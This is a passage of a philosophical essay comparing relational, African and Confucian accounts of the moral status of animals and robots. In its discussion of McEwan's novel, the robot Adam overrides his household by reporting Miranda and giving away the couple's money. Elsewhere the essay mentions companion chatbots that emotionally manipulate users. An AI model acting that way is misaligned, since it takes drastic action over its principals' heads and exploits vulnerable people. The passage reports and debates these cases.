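Barrow focuses on who judges moral status. Gunkel complains that humans have traditionally written the criteria for moral status and then acted as "judge and jury". A social-relational theorist decides case by case instead of applying fixed criteria, but a human still makes every decision. Humans also control much of the evidence, since they invite the robot into the home. Barrow points out that Coeckelbergh, in a review of Gunkel's *The Machine Question*, already noticed the tension between opposing human domination and thinking that it is "up to us to decide".

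By itself, Barrow's argument would also count against accounts that base moral status on the capacity to feel pain, because a human has to judge whether a crab feels pain. As with contractualism, the question is whether human judgement discovers moral status or confers it. If human responses create moral status, it is hard to see how a whole community could be wrong about it. Sætra raises this problem, and Barrow's argument needs it to count against social-relational accounts in particular.

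Suppose the last person on Earth dies and leaves a dog behind. If the dog's status came from human responses, it has now lost that status, although it can still starve. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that interactions with "humans and other beings" could give rise to duties, and in 2013 Coeckelbergh mentioned an animal's place among other animals. A wolf might then get its standing from its pack. But Coeckelbergh immediately moved on from this idea, because we can be as uncertain about relations between animals as about their properties. He turned to the relation between a being and whoever ascribes status to it, and said that humans are the ones who ascribe it.

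The 2025 chapter still says both that humans "need not be the moral reference point" and, a few pages later, that moral standing depends on human subjectivity "in important ways". Sætra suggests that supporters of the account might do better to defend a weak anthropocentrism openly. That would be a respectable position, but they could no longer claim to avoid anthropocentric bias.

### The robot dog and the stray

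Sætra raises an objection from edge cases. People become attached to almost anything, such as the volleyball in the film *Cast Away* or a child's security blanket. If attachment is enough for moral status, the volleyball has it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which attachments count, and by what standard.

People can become strongly attached to machines. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, recalls that owners of AIBO robot dogs held funerals for them when spare parts ran out. Barrow describes a group of soldiers who gave their robot Boomer a funeral and two medals. Other robots of the same model received nothing, so it was evidently the soldiers' history with Boomer that mattered to them.

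Suppose a burglar kicks an AIBO robot dog that a family loves and a stray dog that nobody has ever met. If moral status depends on sentience, he wrongs the stray, but he wrongs only the family when he kicks the AIBO. If status depends on existing relationships, he wrongs the AIBO but not the stray, because the AIBO has a place in a household and the stray has no relationship with anyone. Most people would find this second result backwards. They need not be prejudiced against machines to think so, since they would say the same about a vase that the family loved.

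A follower of Levinas could reply that the burglar does meet the stray dog, and that its face makes a demand on him. But suppose he looks at it and feels nothing. If the dog then makes no demand on him, people have fewer duties the more callous they are. If the dog still makes a demand, his response isn't the source of it, and something else has to explain why the dog makes a demand and the garage door, which he also meets, doesn't. The obvious explanation is a property of the dog, its capacity to suffer.

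Sætra considers a version in which possible relationships are enough for moral status. The stray would count because someone could befriend it, and all Paros would count if people can form relationships with them. But being able to enter into a relationship is also a property, as it is in Metz's theory. And if a relationship requires only a one-sided attachment, the volleyball still has moral status.

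Relationships can also conflict. Jibo was a household robot that its makers advertised as something between a thing and a member of the family. Barrow asks how a social-relational theorist could condemn a stranger who mistreats a family's Jibo but has no relationship with the robot or the family. The family can complain that the stranger wronged *them*, but this gives Jibo no claim of its own. If the family and the stranger are each right from their own point of view, the theory gives a bystander no basis for deciding whether to intervene for Jibo's sake.

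Coeckelbergh answers that moral status is a social fact, established by a community through shared practices and language, rather than a matter of individual opinion. A stranger can therefore be wrong about it, just as a visitor can be wrong about which side of the road to drive on. This works fairly well for Jibo if the community agrees with the family. It doesn't help the stray if the community treats strays as vermin, because their low status is then a social fact too. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to criticise such practices. They cite industrial farming, which treats animals as raw materials, and call this kind of exclusion "defacing" the animal. But a farmer can deface a hen only if he ignores a claim she has, and that claim can't come from his industry's established practice.

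### Do the properties come back?

Sætra's remaining objection is that how we relate to others depends on what they are like. People presumably warm to Paro partly because it looks like a baby seal. If properties produce relationships and relationships produce status, then properties still determine status. He suspects that we would often grant status to the same beings as before.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer this objection by name, though not the other two. They say they never wanted to get rid of properties, only to change their role. They focus on how a being's properties appear to us in a social setting, and they think we read these properties into the being after we have responded to it. They conclude that Sætra has mistaken an effect for a cause, and that the properties-based approach is relationalism in disguise.

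People do sometimes decide how to treat others first and attribute properties to them afterwards. Apologists for slavery, for example, claimed to find inferior minds in people who were already enslaved. But evidence about a property can also come first and change the response. Someone who reads the research on pain in fish may give up fishing without ever having felt close to a fish. Since Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that the response *always* comes first, one such person is enough to refute them.

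They also appeal to Kant's idea that we can never know a thing as it is in itself, only as it appears to us, even though Coeckelbergh rejected that contrast in 2013 and blamed the properties view for relying on it. The idea also gives relationships no advantage, because if we can't know the dog as it is in itself, we can't know its friendship with the family that way either. The dog's yelp is at least as good evidence of pain as the family's behaviour is of love.

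Even so, Sætra's objection doesn't show that the two approaches are the same. Your charm may have caused me to make you a promise, but I am obliged to keep it because I promised. In the same way, a robot's looks may cause an attachment without being the reason the robot matters. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could have said this without claiming anything about what comes first. They would still have had to explain why the attachment creates an obligation to the robot and not just to its owner.

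### European sources and relational allies

Besides Levinas, the two philosophers draw mainly on Jacques Derrida, Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein. The complaint that their sources are largely European is therefore correct, but it proves little, as with other theories. They have done a good deal to meet the charge of Western bias in their choice of premises, since they reject the division between persons and things, which they regard as the main organising principle of Western moral and legal philosophy.

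Puzio observes that these accounts still understand a relationship as an interaction between separate individuals. A face-to-face encounter, for example, needs someone who looks and someone who appears. She reports a different view from sub-Saharan African environmental thought, in which everything belongs to a "web of life" and even a river counts because other lives depend on it. On this view, the river has its status whether or not anyone responds to it. Adopting this premise instead changes the verdict on every being that nobody has met, so the European starting point does affect who counts.

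Gunkel and Coeckelbergh present non-Western relational thought as support for their account. They mention Coeckelbergh's work on a robot for a culture based on ubuntu, an African ethic of humanness, as well as Indigenous writing on kinship with machines and a study of Amerindian thought. But they mostly assume that these traditions agree with Levinas. They don't compare the premises, and they leave further dialogue with Eastern and Indigenous philosophy for the future. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atiure and Ajei also start from ubuntu, but they base a fictional robot's standing on its own relational qualities and social virtues. The two accounts could therefore differ on the standing of a kind and loyal robot that nobody likes.

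They also invoke culture against the charge of relativism, replying that it relies on a "culturally specific" expectation of what ethics should do. They appeal to Charles Ess's ethical pluralism, as Coeckelbergh does for global rules on AI. Barrow objects that a pluralist begins with several basic values, whereas Gunkel refuses to fix any before the encounter. Gunkel can't choose between conflicting responses without a principle for doing so, and supplying one would mean giving up that refusal. Calling the expectation Western doesn't solve this problem, because a family in Nanto would also want to know whether a stranger may kick its robot.

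### Relationships by design

The 2025 chapter calls the social-relational account more inclusive because it can take in animals, ecosystems and artificial intelligence. The account excludes nothing in advance, but that alone doesn't give anything moral status. A theory based on sentience includes an undiscovered species of octopus if those octopuses can feel, while the social-relational account doesn't include them until somebody discovers them and responds in the right way.

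Machines, by contrast, have companies working to make people respond to them. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025), an article on social AI and human moral status, argues that people often make mistakes when they relate morally to others, and that social AI increases the risk. Designers intend social AI to evoke moral responses, and it displays traits and imitates forms of interaction that would matter morally in a human or an animal. The article concludes that we can't take such encounters at face value and need further grounds for telling when a relationship properly confers moral status.

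A product designed to win people's affection is a harder case than the castaway's volleyball, which nobody designed for that purpose. If human responses create moral status, a company could raise its product's status by giving it a warmer voice. The company could then object on the product's behalf when a regulator wanted to switch it off. Nobody designs the animals that people find ugly to be more appealing, so mistaken responses are likely to exclude some beings that can suffer as well as include some that can't.

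The mistakes can also harm the people who make them. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025), in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, warn of emotional manipulation and unwarranted trust. They recommend more transparency and suggest exploring "frictional" design, which interrupts an interaction so that users stop and think. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an analysis that identified six categories of harmful behaviour in 35,390 excerpts from conversations with companion AI. It also mentions a family that sued Character.ai in 2024 after the death of a fourteen-year-old who had used a chatbot extensively.

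*Alignment Is Not Enough* traces the problem to the difficulty of knowing who meets the established criteria for being a moral patient, and proposes a relational framework in response. But the harms it describes are to users. When a chatbot pretends to love a lonely teenager, for example, the teenager is the one who needs protection. Such harms are a good reason to regulate relationships between people and chatbots, and would be even if we knew for certain that chatbots feel nothing.

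Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, look for a criterion that is easier to apply. They base a social robot's status on how irreplaceable it is in a social network. They assess this by how embedded the robot is in people's interactions, how far people depend on its functions, and how strong their emotional connection to it is. A brief infatuation with a robot would presumably not be enough to give it status, and an outsider could check at least the first two factors.

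However, all three dimensions concern what the robot is worth to other people. Each AIBO became harder to replace when the spare parts ran out, but it would be strange if the shortage had raised its moral status. Applied to humans, the criterion would rank a widower whom nobody visits below a popular neighbour. Liu and Wang avoid this result by proposing the criterion only for robots, but they then need to explain why being irreplaceable should ground a robot's status and not a widower's.

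*On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) rejects the social-relational approach and returns to cognitive properties such as rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. This denies moral status to the volleyball, but again makes it difficult to include babies and animals.

### Puzio's deeper relationships

Anna Puzio thinks Coeckelbergh's and Gunkel's accounts are not relational enough. She calls theirs an "as-if properties approach" because, on their account, people treat a robot as if it had certain mental capacities, which are still human ones. She calls her alternative "eco-relational", from the Greek word for house, meaning the whole house that humans share with animals, robots and other things.

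Puzio wants us to understand properties as activities that beings carry out with particular bodies in particular surroundings. Many birds, for example, use mental maps to return to their feeding spots and nesting sites. She thinks it makes no sense to call a dolphin unintelligent because it can't operate a computer. This is good advice for anyone looking for intelligence or sentience, and it corrects the same mistake as using a smell test for dogs that fail the mirror test.

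Puzio also argues that human abilities are never purely human. When a surgeon operates with a robot, the robot changes what the surgeon can see and do, and she calls the result a "hybrid action". More basically, humans could not survive without bacteria, insects and plants.

But depending on something doesn't mean we owe it anything. A surgeon also depends on a scalpel, and all of us depend on oxygen. If every kind of dependence conferred moral status, almost nothing would lack it, and if only some kinds do, we need to know which. Puzio recognises that ethics can't rest "solely on relationships", and mentions dignity as a concept that protects every human life however it appears to others. The concession is sensible, but it leaves her approach needing another account to determine who counts.

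Joshua Gellers, who co-wrote the paper on xenobots, argues in *Not Ecological Enough* (2024) that her approach neglects the environment. He says that she starts from ethical concepts when she should start from whole ethical systems, and that she misrepresents earlier relational work. He would include machines in the moral universe based on their place in, and importance to, the larger environment. A robot that pollinated an orchard might then count for more than a companion robot that did nothing for any ecosystem. This is less human-centred than counting the owner's affection, but a robot's status still depends on what it does for something else.

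Puzio (2024), in *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, replies that she wanted to criticise robot ethics from within, and that systems such as deep ecology would bring their own assumptions. She agrees that robot ethics should be ecologically sound, but finds Gellers's combination of properties and relations too vague to put into practice. She makes the same complaint about his suggestion that the "us" to whom properties appear, in Coeckelbergh's account, could include the non-human world. Making this suggestion precise would answer Sætra's first objection, but it would require explaining how a forest could respond to a robot in a way that amounts to recognising it.

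The philosopher Nancy Jecker worries about the practical results. She argued in her commentary that if humans and non-humans partly constitute each other, no "pure" human is left and the result is "a jumble". She proposed keeping relational theories of persons separate from practical ethics and law. Puzio (2024) answers in *Towards an Eco-Relational Approach* that nobody was ever a pure human, since other people, food and bacteria have shaped and sustained us all. She adds that she does not want to erase every difference between humans, animals and machines.

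Puzio rejects the separation of theory from practice and says the law is already changing. More and more European jurisdictions recognise that animals are not mere things, and the legal scholar Kamil Mamak argues that criminal law should protect people's relationships with robots. These examples give her only limited support, since she acknowledges that most of the legal approaches she cites remain anthropocentric and that many rely on characteristics such as sentience and intelligence. A law that protected your relationship with your robot might also exist entirely for your sake, like Kant's duties concerning dogs.

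Responsibility is the more pressing problem. Suppose a robot-assisted operation goes wrong and the patient sues. A judge who learns that the operation was a hybrid action still has to decide whether the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer is liable. In the first article, Puzio asks how beings that exist only through their relationships can be accountable, but leaves the question open. Under Jecker's proposal, the judge could set that question aside and ask, as courts do now, who was negligent.

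## African accounts under the three tests

Speakers of several African languages can say that a living human being is not a person. Jecker and colleagues cite a Yoruba phrase from Nigeria for someone who has fallen short of being a person, and an Akan phrase from Ghana used to praise an admirable neighbour as "truly a person". Speakers use these phrases to judge how well someone has lived with others, not whether they are biologically human.

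### Personhood as merit

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti built an account of persons on this idea. He complained that Western philosophers define a person by some feature of the "lone individual", such as rationality, will or memory. On the African view as he described it, the community makes someone a person, and nobody is born one. Human beings become persons gradually as they take their place among others, and they usually become more fully persons with age.

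Personhood in this sense is a merit that people earn, like being a good doctor, but nobody has to earn moral status. It is wrong to torture a swindler even though he may have very little personhood, and a newborn has moral status before it has had time to earn anything.

Metz thinks that Menkiti confused moral status with moral merit. Western philosophers propose rationality, will and memory as grounds of moral status, and none of them claims that having a memory makes anyone virtuous. Menkiti was therefore comparing an African account of merit with Western accounts of moral status. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye was more careful. He held that even a human being who is not a person is no "beast or a tree", and that others owe him certain conduct. But Jecker and colleagues read Gyekye and many other African scholars as holding that moral status itself rises with moral excellence and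 falls with moral failure. On that reading, a swindler has lower moral status than his victims, and it is hard to see how a baby could have earned high moral status.

### Metz's account step by step

Metz keeps the African emphasis on relationships but wants the swindler and the baby to have moral status. He first rejects accounts that make moral status depend on too demanding a relationship. In the original version of Nel Noddings's ethics of care, for example, you have duties only to those who respond to your care or would respond to it. Metz objects that this leaves out starving strangers in distant countries, and people with Alzheimer's disease who can no longer respond to anyone.

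Metz's own account starts from communion, which combines identity and solidarity. People *identify* with each other when they think of themselves as a "we" and cooperate on shared goals. They show *solidarity* when they help each other out of sympathy and for the other's sake. Coates, in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status*, illustrates why Metz needs both. A corporation's staff may think of themselves as a "we" without caring how anyone else is doing, and a philanthropist may care about people with whom he feels no connection, so neither relationship is communal. A good family has both parts, and Metz says English speakers would call the combination friendship, or love in a broad sense.

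A being can take part in communion as a subject, by identifying with others and caring about them, or as an object, when others identify with it and care about it. A dog that could do neither of the first two things could still be an object, because we can share its goals and make its life better. Moral status depends on which of these roles a being is capable of:

| Role in communion with humans | Moral status | Metz's examples |
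|---|---|---|
| Subject and object | Full, which he calls dignity | Typical humans |
| Object, and subject to a limited extent | Partial, the highest among animals | Perhaps chimpanzees and gorillas |
| Object only | Partial, in varying degrees | Dogs, mice, fish |
| Neither | None | Rocks, shrubs, mosquitoes |

"Capable" means able in principle, without any change to the being's nature. A man too drunk to sympathise with anyone is still a subject, and an animal that nobody has discovered, or that disgusts everyone who sees it, is still an object. The stray dog that had no standing on some versions of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's view therefore has some standing on Metz's.

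On Metz's account, only large differences in capacity affect moral status. If dogs are slightly easier to befriend than cats, cats are still "pulled into" the same status as dogs. He gives the same answer to the worry that warm people would outrank cold ones, though he accepts that an angel with a vastly greater capacity for love might outrank us all.

Metz adds two rules for conflicts. We may not sacrifice the urgent interests of a being with partial status for the trivial interests of one with full status, but when urgent interests conflict, those of the being with full status take priority. In a chapter of Tosam and Masitera's *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023), he applies the rules to farming. Factory farming of chickens would be justified if people had no other source of protein, but not if they could eat plants instead. Clearing animals' habitats to grow maize would be justified if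 people needed the food, but not if it only gave shoppers a slightly different kind of maize.

### The three judgements

Metz claims that his account explains three judgements, and that other theories cannot explain all three. The first is that animals and humans have the same kind of moral status in different degrees. Suppose you are starving with another person and a pig, and you have a gun. Metz thinks you may shoot the pig to feed the two of you, but may not shoot the person to feed yourself and the pig. On his account, the pig and the person both have moral status because of their capacity for communion, and the person's capacity is much greater.

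Metz's account is neater than Warren's seven principles, but the choice in his example can be explained without unequal status. Metz asks whether people who think humans and animals are equals would flip a coin to choose between them. Singer wouldn't, because he thinks death is usually a greater loss to a human than to a pig. To show that status explains the choice, Metz would need a case in which the pig had as much to lose as the person.

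The second judgement is that a human with severe mental incapacities has a higher status than an animal with the same inner properties, which blocks the argument from species overlap. Neither can be a subject of communion, but Metz argues that typical humans are much more able to include the human in a "we", sympathise with her and help her. His evidence is that we do far more for such people than for animals.

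Molefe (2017), in *A critique of Thad Metz's African theory of moral status*, replies that this begs the question. We do more for these people because we already believe that they have a higher status, and the critic is asking whether that belief is justified. People also do more for some beings for reasons unrelated to status. Molefe imagines a rich South African who lavishes care on her pet and does little for her maid's mentally impaired daughter, which does not show that the pet has the higher status.

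Metz answers that he is talking about what humans generally do for a kind of being, not what one employer does for one pet. He adds that the incapacitated human's biological, psychological and social nature is more like ours than any animal's is. This answers the employer example, but societies have often neglected people with severe disabilities, and Metz would not take that as evidence of low status. He would have to attribute the neglect to prejudice, just as he would attribute neglect of an ugly animal to disgust. But if disgust doesn't lower a being's status, it is unclear why our warmth towards those who resemble us should raise it. In a footnote, Metz asks whether his theory ranks cute animals above ugly ones, but he doesn't answer.

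The second judgement also has a drawback, because the incapacitated human gets a higher status than a pig but a lower one than everyone else. Metz also gives a middle rank to "extreme psychopaths", who cannot care about others at all. He thinks that many autistic people have full status, since they can cooperate with others and act for their sake. The philosophers Samuel and Fayemi object that his view would support the domination of incapacitated people. Metz replies that if it is wrong to hurt animals for trivial reasons, it is even more wrong to hurt these humans. But he also says that if a hospital could save only one of two patients, it should choose the one who can commune with others over the one who has no awareness of other people. Jecker and colleagues, who otherwise borrow from his theory, suspect an ableist bias in its appeal to "normal" human relationships.

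The third judgement is that a newborn has a higher status than a foetus in the middle or late stages of pregnancy. Metz thinks babies are easier to sympathise with and help because they cry, look people in the eye and feed by mouth, whereas he describes a foetus as by its nature "cloistered". Neither a newborn nor a foetus can be a subject of communion yet. An embryo cannot be an object of communion either, because its life cannot go better or worse for it.

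Metz admits that a foetus at thirty weeks and a baby born prematurely at thirty weeks are sometimes biologically identical, but he insists that they function differently. But if being inside the womb lowers the foetus's status, it is hard to see why being alone on an island doesn't lower Robinson Crusoe's. Both are out of reach because of where they are, and both could join us without becoming a different kind of being.

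Metz says he bases moral status on the capacity for communion rather than the potential for it because he already thought that early abortion is permissible and infanticide is wrong. He advises readers who think abortion is as wrong as infanticide to use potential instead. Because he designed the theory to agree with his judgement about foetuses, that agreement is only weak evidence for the theory.

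### Friendship with humans as the measure

Metz concedes that his theory contains "an irreducible appeal to humanity", because every being's status depends on how far it can commune with typical humans. But he denies that the theory is objectionably anthropocentric, since it does not reduce animals to instruments and gives no weight to species as such. If a chimpanzee turned out to love others as fully as we do, it would have full status.

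Molefe tests Metz's theory by imagining Martians who have exactly our capacity for friendship and use it among themselves, but who for some biological reason cannot interact with humans in any way. On Metz's theory they have no moral status. Molefe finds this arbitrary, because they have the capacity that is supposed to matter and lack only a connection with us.

In the Tosam and Masitera volume, Metz accepts the result and defends it. He argues that if nothing we do could help or harm the Martians, we would have no duties to them. They might still be valuable, and even have dignity, but moral status concerns duties. That is a fair answer to the case as Molefe describes it.

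It works less well if we can reach the Martians. Suppose our rockets can bomb their cities or bring them medicine, but they can love only one another. We could care for them, so they would be objects of communion with us, but they could not be subjects. Metz, who had considered a creature like this earlier, thought that he would have more reason to rescue a species that could befriend us, and that his theory gives rational beings who can't fully share a life with us less status than humans and more than animals. But a Martian philosopher using the same method would put Martians at the top and humans in the middle. At most one of these rankings can be right if, as Jaworska and Tannenbaum hold, moral status gives every moral agent the same reasons.

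Metz avoids the contradiction by limiting his theory to what *human* agents owe. Molefe had asked about an Earth where humans have died out and Martians mistreat the goats, and Metz grants that his theory does not cover the Martians' duties. He argues that moral words get part of their meaning from what their users first applied them to, so Martians with a different history might mean something different by "wrong". Even if they do, we should be able to say whether the Martians wrong the goats in our own sense of the word, just as we can say in English that it rains on planets where nobody speaks English.

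The theory therefore gets a mixed result. It passes a simple species swap, since a Martian who could share a life with us would be our equal. A being can also have moral status without any human noticing it. The last man would wrong the animals he killed, because humans are capable of caring for them. But the theory still measures everyone's capacity for love by whether they can love humans.

Kai Horsthemke thinks that no African theory could escape the charge of anthropocentrism. In *Animals and African Ethics* (2015), he points to the maxim "a person is a person through other persons", which leaves animals out, and to the custom of calling wicked people "animals". Metz (2017), in *How to Ground Animal Rights on African Values*, replies that the maxim needn't cover the whole of morality. People who live by it would still say that someone who tortures animals for fun lacks virtue, and would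 often give the animal's pain as a reason. Metz admits that calling a murderer an animal suggests a low opinion of animals, but argues that the metaphor doesn't imply that they have no claims on us.

Horsthemke also argues that dogs, dolphins, elephants and crows can cooperate and act for the sake of others, and so should be our equals under Metz's own theory. Metz answers that a subject of communion must be able to think about another's mind, and nobody has shown that dogs or birds can do this. Friendship seems to require less than this. A small child may comfort a crying friend well before she can think about what the friend thinks, and we would still call her friendly.

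### Caterpillars, rivers and knives

Samuel and Fayemi also complain that Metz gives moral status only to individuals, not to species. Metz replies that if you wiped out a species of beetle for a trivial benefit, you would feel guilty about the individual beetles and about any animals and people who suffered from the loss, but you would probably feel no further guilt towards the species. He treats guilt as a better sign of moral status than shame, since people are also ashamed of being poor or ugly. Elsewhere, however, he says that insects probably have no moral status, because they have no aims we could share and no welfare we could protect. If our guilt about the individual beetles is good evidence of moral status, he must be wrong about insects.

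Metz says that an older African worldview can easily forbid stamping on a caterpillar for fun. In this traditional "chain of being", God's energy, or vital force, runs through everything that exists, so even the lowest things have some. Ancestors have more of it than living humans, humans more than animals, animals more than plants, and plants more than rocks. Metz keeps the idea of a ranking but removes the vital force, because he wants a theory that people can accept without believing in invisible powers. The caterpillar then has no place in the ranking, and any reason to spare it has to come from its effect on someone else.

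Coates argues that Metz excludes too much by his own standards. Metz says that we can show solidarity only with a being that has a quality of life. His main reason is that knives and cancers might otherwise have moral status. A knife can be a good example of its kind, and a collector may care about keeping it sharp for its own sake. Coates replies that Metz doesn't need the condition. Communion requires identity as well as solidarity, and even a devoted collector doesn't think of himself and his knives as a "we". Coates also doubts that typical humans could feel solidarity with cancers at all.

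Without the condition, the question is whether typical humans can commune with trees and rivers, and Coates thinks there is good evidence that they can. Many African writers on the environment report a sense of belonging with the whole of nature. Godfrey Tangwa, for example, writes of "peaceful coexistence between earth, plants, animals and humans". Paul Taylor described how a naturalist who watches one organism long enough may come to care how its life goes and to see the world from its standpoint, even if it isn't conscious. Coates therefore adds two levels below the sentient animals in Metz's ranking, first organisms that feel nothing and then inanimate things such as soils and waters that help sustain life.

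He admits that anyone who finds it absurd to owe something to a river may take this as a reason to reject Metz's theory. Giving the river moral status also makes the theory more inclusive without making it less human-centred. The river has moral status because people can feel at one with it, and cancers lack it because people can't feel at one with them, so if human psychology changed, which things have moral status would change too.

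Robots are harder to exclude from moral status than knives. Other military robots besides Boomer have inspired affection. Jecker and colleagues report that soldiers organised missions to rescue damaged robots, and that a mechanic who repaired them compared his work to an emergency-room doctor's. If testimony from naturalists shows that humans can commune with a plant, the soldiers' behaviour is some evidence that humans can commune with a robot. Coates could reply that the soldiers would stop feeling this way if they kept in mind what the robot was. But people might also stop feeling communion with a river if they kept in mind that it feels nothing.

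The "web of life" views that Coates draws on can avoid this dependence on human feelings if belonging to the web is itself what gives a thing moral status. They would then be less human-centred than either Metz's account or Coates's. According to Kevin Behrens, whom Coates quotes, many African theorists believe that natural things form a community in which people should live in harmony. Behrens includes in this community everything that helps sustain living things.

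Such views have difficulty guiding action when the interests of members of the web conflict. The malaria parasite and the child it infects both belong to the web. A doctor who treats the child is surely right, but the dependence of everything in the web on other things doesn't explain why. A defender could rank the members, as the chain of being does, but would then need a basis for the ranking as well as for membership.

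### Klara and Adam

The debate about robots has centred on two characters from novels. Jecker and colleagues chose them partly because African thought had little influence on AI ethics. They cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines in which African countries appeared only through international organisations.

Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is a solar-powered companion to Josie, a sick girl. She is loyal and attentive, and the family grows fond of her. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is a brilliant robot who lives with Charlie and his girlfriend Miranda. Adam discovers that Miranda once lied in court to convict a man who had raped her closest friend, and he reports her to the authorities. He also gives away the money he earned for the couple, who were relying on it. Miranda goes to prison, the couple's plan to adopt a small boy is in danger, and Charlie smashes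 Adam's head with a hammer. Charlie learns only afterwards that Adam was sentient.

In the account Jecker and colleagues take from ubuntu, someone is a person if and only if they commune with others and show virtues, such as kindness and loyalty, that support a community. By this standard, Klara is a person whether or not she feels anything, because she meets both conditions. Adam meets neither, so he is not a person, although he can feel, reason and deliberate about right and wrong. A utilitarian or a Kantian would accept Adam and be unsure about Klara.

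Metz's theory seems to agree with the utilitarian and the Kantian here, although it is African and relational. If Klara has no feelings, she can't sympathise with Josie and has no welfare for Josie to protect, so she has no status at all. Adam has a welfare, and Charlie and Miranda later agree that he cared for them in his own way. Metz bases status on the capacity for communion rather than skill at it, so Adam would not lose his status even if he was a bad housemate.

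The two accounts disagree because Jecker and colleagues reintroduce merit. When they say that Adam is not a person, they are partly judging his conduct, as an Akan speaker might judge a neighbour's. That seems a poor basis for deciding what anyone may do to him. They see this danger and say that any social being deserves some respect, that Adam was "not a mere object", and that Charlie was wrong to attack him so violently. But if a sentient being's feelings don't matter in themselves, this protection depends on Adam's place in a household that had come to despise him. Klara ends up in a junkyard after Josie no longer needs her. If Klara is a person, this is a serious wrong, yet Jecker and colleagues mention it only as a sign that she has served her purpose.

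They also hold that, other things being equal, both humans and robots should save a human before a robot. They apply this even to "Klara-Q+", an imaginary successor who can relate to people better than any human can. By their own criterion she should come first, but they put her below humans because "our standpoint is a human one". The Routleys rejected this inference because the fact that humans do the judging doesn't mean that humans must be favoured. The account passes the species swap when it allows a robot to be a person, but fails it when it ranks Klara-Q+ below humans.

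John-Stewart Gordon objected in a commentary, *The African Relational Account of Social Robots* (2022). He is inclined to think that robots like those in the novels would be entitled to moral and legal personhood, though he expects such robots only in the distant future. Jecker, Atiure and Ajei set out his main objections and answer them in *Two Steps Forward* (2022).

Gordon argues that Adam behaved well because lying in court is wrong and he judged the matter impartially. If an ubuntu framework denies that Adam is a person, Gordon says, it is "deeply wrong". Jecker and colleagues reply that Miranda lied out of loyalty to her friend and to stop a dangerous man. They say that Adam deliberately brought his family to despair without discussing it with them, and that a small boy suffered for it. They also make the man more dangerous than in their first article, since the friend killed herself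 after the rape in that version but he murdered her in the reply.

Even if Jecker and colleagues are right about Adam's conduct, the objection stands. A human who reported his sister for perjury and gave away the family's savings might be a disloyal brother, but nobody would conclude that his life mattered less. Their reply to Gordon is stronger against his other claim, that intelligence in a machine always serves all its abilities together. They answer that this may be true of how machines work, but it doesn't show that intelligence alone makes anything a person. A chess computer, for example, is intelligent but is not a person.

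Gordon also finds their exceptions arbitrary. They would save Klara before Hitler or Slobodan Milošević, and he asks why not before someone who has killed fewer people. They answer that the number of victims isn't decisive, because Klara is a person and the two men are not. They say Adam isn't a person either, though he killed nobody. But if lacking social virtues is enough to lose one's place to a robot, the exception could cover any thoroughly selfish human, which makes it much larger than they seem to intend.

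They answer Gordon's charge of speciesism by saying that their preference for humans rests on our connection with other humans, and that aliens without that connection might judge differently. Like Williams's example of the burning building, this may justify a human in saving another human, but it doesn't show that humans have a higher status. It also gives Klara no reason to save a stranger instead of another robot. They also place no value on robots' relationships with other robots or with animals, so two robots devoted to each other, or a robot shepherd devoted to its sheep, would gain no moral status from their devotion.

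### How African is Metz's theory?

Molefe doubts that Metz's theory is really African. He notes that many Africans count the dead and the not-yet-born as members of the community, while Metz gives an embryo no status and relies on judgements about abortion that Molefe considers typically Western. Metz also denies that we clearly owe anything to a dead body, though he thinks mistreating one may wrong the relatives or the person who once lived. But he suggests we might still think of a dead body as part of a "we", which could give it a low status.

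Metz replies that a theory can be African without being unique to Africa or accepted by every African, just as baseball is American although the Japanese and Cubans play it. He claims only that ideas about community are more prominent in sub-Saharan thought than in most other places, and that his theory draws on them. He says he is not looking for an "authentic" African ethic, and adds that authenticity is more of a European value than an African one. That is a clever reply to someone who wants a pure tradition, but Molefe's more specific point about abortion doesn't depend on purity.

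Horsthemke, by contrast, doesn't question that the theory is African, and thinks its African character is why it fails animals. Coates doubts only one part of the theory, Metz's requirement of a quality of life. He argues that many African environmental writers see people as standing in communal relationships with plants, soil and water, and that the requirement misdescribes the relationship Metz set out to capture.

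These critics address different parts of the theory. The central premise, that moral status depends on communal relationships, can reasonably be called African. Some of the judgements that Metz uses as evidence, and his decision to leave out ancestors and vital force, come from elsewhere or are at least meant for a worldwide audience. Dismissing the theory because of this mixture would commit the genetic fallacy, but separating the parts shows which verdicts depend on which parts. If we replace his judgement about abortion with the view that the not-yet-born already belong to the community, potential becomes the more natural ground for moral status, and embryos gain status. If we restore vital force, caterpillars and rocks gain status. Neither change lowers the status of typical adult humans or pigs.

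African philosophers disagree about anthropocentrism, and calling either side un-African would not settle the matter. Molefe says that Africans typically see nature as valuable in its own right, and that an African moral theory must therefore avoid anthropocentrism. But the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu wrote that what is good in general is "what promotes human interests", and Gyekye called concern for human welfare the foundation of African ethics. Molefe complains that their position has come to dominate the tradition.

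Metz says that it matters little what people call his theory, and that what matters most is how well it fits our firm judgements about who has moral status. But he calls his judgements about abortion "the common ones", and Molefe objects that they are not common in sub-Saharan Africa.

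## Confucian, Japanese and Indigenous accounts under the three tests

Jecker and colleagues counted Klara as a person partly because she played her part in a household so well. Confucian ethics is also concerned with how people play their parts. The business ethicist Tae Wan Kim draws on it to propose giving robots rites instead of rights, an idea he developed with Alan Strudler.

### Rites instead of rights

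The Chinese word *li*, usually translated as "rite" or "ritual", refers to arranging vessels in a religious setting. Confucian writers extended it to everyday conduct, such as giving presents and speaking politely. A handshake, for example, is a rite: we both put out our hands, and neither of us has to order or force the other. Kim defines a rite as a series of acts, usually by more than one agent, that together have a symbolic meaning. Through these acts, the participants recognise the value of what they are doing together and take a stance towards one another.

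In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, Confucius calls his student Zigong a vessel, specifically a jade vessel for sacrifices. Such a vessel is sacred because of its place in the ceremony, however little it holds. Kim thinks people gain value in a similar way, and compares them to the dancers in a ballet. The dance is beautiful when each dancer performs the right steps, even if no single dancer is beautiful.

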